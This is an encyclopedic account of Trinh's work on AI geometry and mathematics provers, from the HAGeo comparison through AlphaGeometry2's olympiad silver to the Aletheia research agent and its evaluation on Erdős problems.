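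HAGeo had an hour and a half on 64 processor cores, far less hardware than AlphaGeometry used in the *Nature* test. But HAGeo's engine was much faster, averaging 1.75 seconds on the 30 problems against 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine. It could also reason about two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's engine could not. The test therefore compares two whole systems and cannot measure how good the language model's suggestions are. Measuring that would require running random points and the model's points through the same engine, with the same number of attempts.

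Duan and colleagues also collected 409 harder problems, with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7 by users of a mathematics platform. In the results below, HAGeo and the random method each had 2,048 attempts per problem:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to under 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to under 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
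| 5 to under 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

This comparison put AlphaGeometry at a disadvantage. To fit the machine, the researchers kept 16 partial solutions in its search instead of 512, and they stopped each engine run after 60 seconds. The engine averages 43 seconds on easier problems, so it probably reached that limit often. The gap between HAGeo and random points is more informative because both used the same fast engine. It shows that choosing good points still matters, especially on problems of medium difficulty.

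With 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved 287 problems, but only nine of the 65 rated 5 or higher. *GenesisGeo* (2025), a report on another geometry prover, notes that purely symbolic search can become inefficient as the number of possible constructions grows, so a trained model might be more useful on the hardest problems. These results do not test that.

### The reply in the AlphaGeometry2 paper

Chervonyi and colleagues, including Trinh, responded to the algebraic approach in February 2025. They wrote that AlphaGeometry reasons directly about points, lines and circles because this is more "human-like" and better suited to applying the research to other fields. They also objected, correctly, that Sinha and colleagues' gold-medal result covered only a subset of olympiad problems. However, the original claim that AlphaGeometry was close to gold rested on the same 30 problems.

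The first part of the reply has some support, since people can follow AlphaGeometry's proofs and Wu's method does not produce readable ones. But it does not work against HAGeo, which appeared ten months later and also writes proofs in geometric steps. The argument about other fields is stronger against HAGeo, because HAGeo's rules about midpoints and perpendiculars are useful only in geometry, while Trinh's way of generating problems and training a model on the hidden constructions could in principle work elsewhere. In the Lean discussion, Jason Rute considered whether it would do so the most important question to follow up, and noted that researchers had already used a somewhat similar approach for symbolic integration.

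Apart from the gaps in rigour, the objections do little to undermine Trinh's engine or his method of producing training data. They do weaken the case that olympiad geometry at this level requires a neural network. Learned constructions raised the number of problems solved from 18 with the older rules to 25, but this gain now looks like a poor measure of the network's value, because better rules and a faster engine solved 28.

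## AlphaGeometry2, research mathematics and Trinh's present role, 2024–2026

Trinh and his colleagues designed AlphaGeometry2 to overcome the main limits of the first program, which were its narrow formal language, slow symbolic engine and small language model. The February 2025 paper lists him and Yuri Chervonyi first among its ten authors, as equal contributors. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) also names them as leaders of the system's development, and Luong as leader of the wider effort.

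AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 (84%) of the full set of 50 entries from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 (54%) for its predecessor. AlphaGeometry2's total is about one problem higher than the average gold medallist's.

### A wider language and a faster engine

The first AlphaGeometry's language had nine kinds of statement and could express 66% of the entries. The *Nature* paper's figure of 75% excluded combinatorial geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues added questions that ask for an angle or a ratio, linear equations between lengths or angles, and statements about movement, such as that one point stays on a fixed circle while another moves. They also allowed a point to satisfy three or more conditions. For example, if I is the centre of the circle inscribed in triangle ABC and IA = 2·IB, the figure cannot be drawn by placing one point after another, because the last condition restricts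 the triangle itself.

These additions raised coverage to 88%. The remaining 12% consists of solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations and problems with an arbitrary number of points.

The engine needs a drawing, so the team wrote a program that finds one numerically. It puts the coordinates of all the points into one list, *x*, and writes each exact condition *c* as f_c(*x*) = 0. Starting from a rough layout, it moves the points to reduce

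Σ f_c(*x*)² + penalties,

where the penalties grow if points are in the wrong order or nearly coincide. A second numerical method then refines the layout. The program found drawings for 43 of the 44 entries that the language can express.

To avoid translating every problem by hand, the team gave Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, several dozen translations as examples. Gemini then translated each problem five times and merged the results. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems.

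AlphaGeometry2's proofs also list some facts that the engine takes from the drawing, such as two points being distinct. This partly answers the Lean users' complaints, since readers can now see these assumptions, but the program still checks them on a drawing instead of proving them.

The new engine can handle two names for one point. Suppose lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle. The language model can propose a second point, X′, where *a* meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on *b*, then X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle. This is often easier than a direct proof because the engine can use the equal angles that follow from X′ being on the circle.

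Most of the work on the engine was to make it faster. The old one tried each rule on every combination of points, and in the worst case its search for similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points. The new one goes through all sets of three points once, stores a code for each triangle's shape, and reports a similar pair whenever a code recurs. It finds circles in a similar way, by looking for two points from which a segment spans the same angle. The team also rewrote the Gaussian elimination in C++, a faster programming language. On 25 problems that neither engine could solve without added points, the average running time fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds.

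### The new model and the shared search

Without a language model, the new engine solved 16 of the 50 entries, only two more than the old one. Its speed helped more with producing training data and trying constructions. The team generated about 300 million theorems from random diagrams up to twice as large as before, with proofs up to ten times as long. Half of the examples contained auxiliary constructions, compared with 9% in the first data set.

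The new language models use Gemini's architecture, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Before proposing a point, a model receives three lists: facts the engine has proved, further facts it could prove by assuming the goal is true, and other facts that hold in the drawing. The first AlphaGeometry's model received only the problem and the points added so far.

Several searches run at once, using models of different sizes. They also differ in whether they add one point or several at a time, and whether they explore a few approaches deeply or many briefly. After each failed attempt, the engine writes the facts it has proved about the original diagram into a shared database, where every other search can use them. It leaves out facts about the added points, because those points do not exist in the other searches.

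The team also tried different models. Training on ordinary English instead of the formal language did not change the number of problems solved, and neither did pretraining on other mathematics. A model that also received the diagram did no better on its own. But these models proposed slightly different points, so combining them in the shared search helped.

The new system solved 38 entries with what the paper calls the first AlphaGeometry's setup, which suggests that the shared search and the extra models contributed only about four of the 42. One model had already solved 27, the first AlphaGeometry's total, after 250 training steps. The published comparisons do not show how much the language model's training contributed, because they do not include the new engine with points chosen at random or by rules of thumb, the alternatives that later did so well in Duan and colleagues' test.

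AlphaGeometry2 attempted but failed to solve two entries, the sixth problems of 2018 and 2023. Both involve techniques that the engine lacks, such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. The system solved 20 of 30 entries made from the hardest geometry problems that experts had nominated for the olympiad but the organisers had not used.

### Silver at the 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind submitted solutions from AlphaGeometry2 and another system, AlphaProof, for marking under the rules of that year's olympiad. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, earning seven points. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. Together the systems earned 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold.

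Its problem, the fourth, concerns a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB, and the line AI meets the circumscribed circle again at P. Points X and Y lie on line BC so that the line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch the inscribed circle. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

Angle arguments rarely work well when a problem involves both midpoints and the centre of an inscribed circle, so contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 added one point, E, on line BI with ∠AEB = 90°. This made triangle ABE similar to YBI and triangle ALE similar to IPC, which linked the midpoint L to the angles at P. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, gave the proof full marks.

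AlphaGeometry2 needed 19 seconds after people had translated the problem. AlphaProof took up to three days on its problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems did not work under contest conditions, so the medal comparison applies only to the quality of their answers.

### From formal proofs to ordinary language

Because AlphaGeometry2's language models train on whole proofs, Chervonyi and colleagues tested whether the models could write a proof without the engine. They drew 32 attempts at each olympiad problem and checked each step separately by giving the engine only that step's premises and cited rule. The models made few grammatical mistakes, and most steps were sound or at least appeared correct, but no model could produce a complete proof without further tuning. Larger models did about as well as small ones. The result shows that the models had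 learned much more than where to put a point, but the paper's conclusion that they are "quite capable" of generating full proofs is too strong.

Google DeepMind had also tried the 2024 problems with a system that reasoned in ordinary language, and reported "great promise" but no score. A year later this approach replaced the formal systems in its olympiad entry. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced 35 points, from five complete solutions. Gemini Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, read the official problems and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked and approved the solutions, but their approval did not cover how the system had produced them.

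Luong and Lockhart list Trinh among 35 "leads and key contributors" to this result, along with Chervonyi and others from the AlphaGeometry2 team, but do not say what he did.

He was also the eighteenth of 20 authors of the tests behind that effort, and the paper does not mark him as a core contributor. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, assembled 400 questions with short answers, 60 problems that require a proof, and 1,000 proofs with marks from human experts. They reworded many existing problems or changed the numbers, so that a model could not rely on a remembered solution. The harder half of the proof problems exposed a large gap between finding an answer and justifying it:

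| Model (2025) | Short answers | Harder proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, olympiad version | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 3.8% |

Google DeepMind used these tests while developing the model in the first row, which may have raised that model's score. On six proof problems taken directly from the 2025 United States olympiad, a heavier version of Grok 4 scored 76.2% and Gemini scored 69.0%.

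Olympiad gold was soon no longer limited to the largest laboratories. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model that also scored 35 on the 2025 problems. Without repeated rounds of checking and repair, the model reached only the bronze level.

### Aletheia

By then Trinh's colleagues had turned to research mathematics, where a proof may run to dozens of pages and depend on results scattered through the literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think. Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley, led the project with Le and Luong. Trinh is the second author but not a project lead.

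Aletheia has three parts, each making its own calls to a Gemini model. A generator writes a solution in ordinary language, and a verifier looks for errors. If the verifier finds one, a reviser changes the solution and the verifier checks it again. The cycle ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the system reaches a set number of attempts. Aletheia can also search the web. No symbolic engine or proof checker guarantees the result, so a wrong proof can pass if the verifier misses the error.

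A separate verifier helps because a model can detect flaws in a finished answer that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues suggest this may happen because training rewards guessing, or because the long reasoning that led to a wrong answer makes that answer look better supported than it is.

On the harder olympiad proofs, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. On an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Declining to answer is useful because experts have limited time to check proofs.

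In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This larger trial gives a better idea of how often the system fails. Feng, Trinh and colleagues reported the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Trinh is again the second author, out of 24, and the paper describes his contribution as engineering.

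The verifier passed 212 answers. Human experts could classify 200 of them:

| Experts' judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 |

More than two-thirds of the answers that passed Aletheia's own check were wrong. Many of the technically correct ones were trivial, because the system had interpreted the questions in ways that made them easy.

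Most of the 13 good answers were not new. In five cases Aletheia found a published solution, and in four it rediscovered one that people later located. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. That left four apparently new results, two of which answered only part of a problem. The abstract of the Erdős study, as revised in February, still gave the number as five. More such corrections are likely, because nobody can search the whole literature. A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without identifying the source, a danger the study calls "subconscious plagiarism".

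Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten problems that academic mathematicians had solved but not published. It ran twice and answered the same six problems each time. Most of the experts consulted judged the better answer to each problem correct, although two of the seven who assessed Problem 8 disagreed. On its own, one run got four right and the other got five. Trinh co-wrote the paper on this test with 16 others.

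Aletheia's most advanced result without human help was a general formula for eigenweights, constants that appear in certain formulas of arithmetic geometry. Feng and two colleagues had calculated only some examples. Aletheia found the formula with methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to them. Feng posed the questions and wrote the paper, while Aletheia supplied all the mathematics.

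### Rating autonomy and novelty

Few people can judge a result in a specialised field, so announcements about AI and mathematics are easy to exaggerate. The Aletheia paper proposes to rate each result on two scales. The first is for autonomy: H for mainly human work, C for a collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A for mathematics that came essentially from the AI. The second runs from 0 to 4 for significance. The team placed its own results as follows:

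| Level | Meaning | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for a contest or a doctoral exercise | Three of the Erdős answers (A) |
| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper | Erdős Problem 1051 (A) |
| 2 | Publishable in a research journal | Eigenweights (A); two collaborations (C); two mainly human papers (H) |
| 3 | A major advance, fit for one of the top five journals | None |
| 4 | A landmark of its generation | None |

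Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to influential ones, so a rating of A2 doesn't mean the system works at a mathematician's level. The team was also rating its own work, and had only submitted the level 2 papers for publication. But it openly reported that Aletheia made no progress without human help on most of the research problems it tried. Training it to search the web greatly reduced invented references, but it still attributed results to real papers that did not contain them.

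AI mathematics has since gone far beyond level 2. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an OpenAI model in May 2026 disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances in the plane. On 20 November L. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude and released in Lean.

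### Trinh's post and his collaborators

The latest evidence of Trinh's employer is the 6 March 2026 revision of the Aletheia paper, which lists outside affiliations for seven mathematicians but none for Trinh, which implies that he was at Google DeepMind. His position at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed. An undated National University of Singapore alumni profile of Luong lists Trinh as a former member of the New Turing Institute, a non-profit for training AI researchers that Luong co-founded.

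According to his Google Research profile, Luong is a Principal Scientist and Director of Research at Google DeepMind and has led its Superhuman Reasoning team since 2024. The profile is also undated, but Luong and Mirrokni (2026) wrote about the company's research mathematics on its website in February. Le left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, and Wu had already left for xAI.
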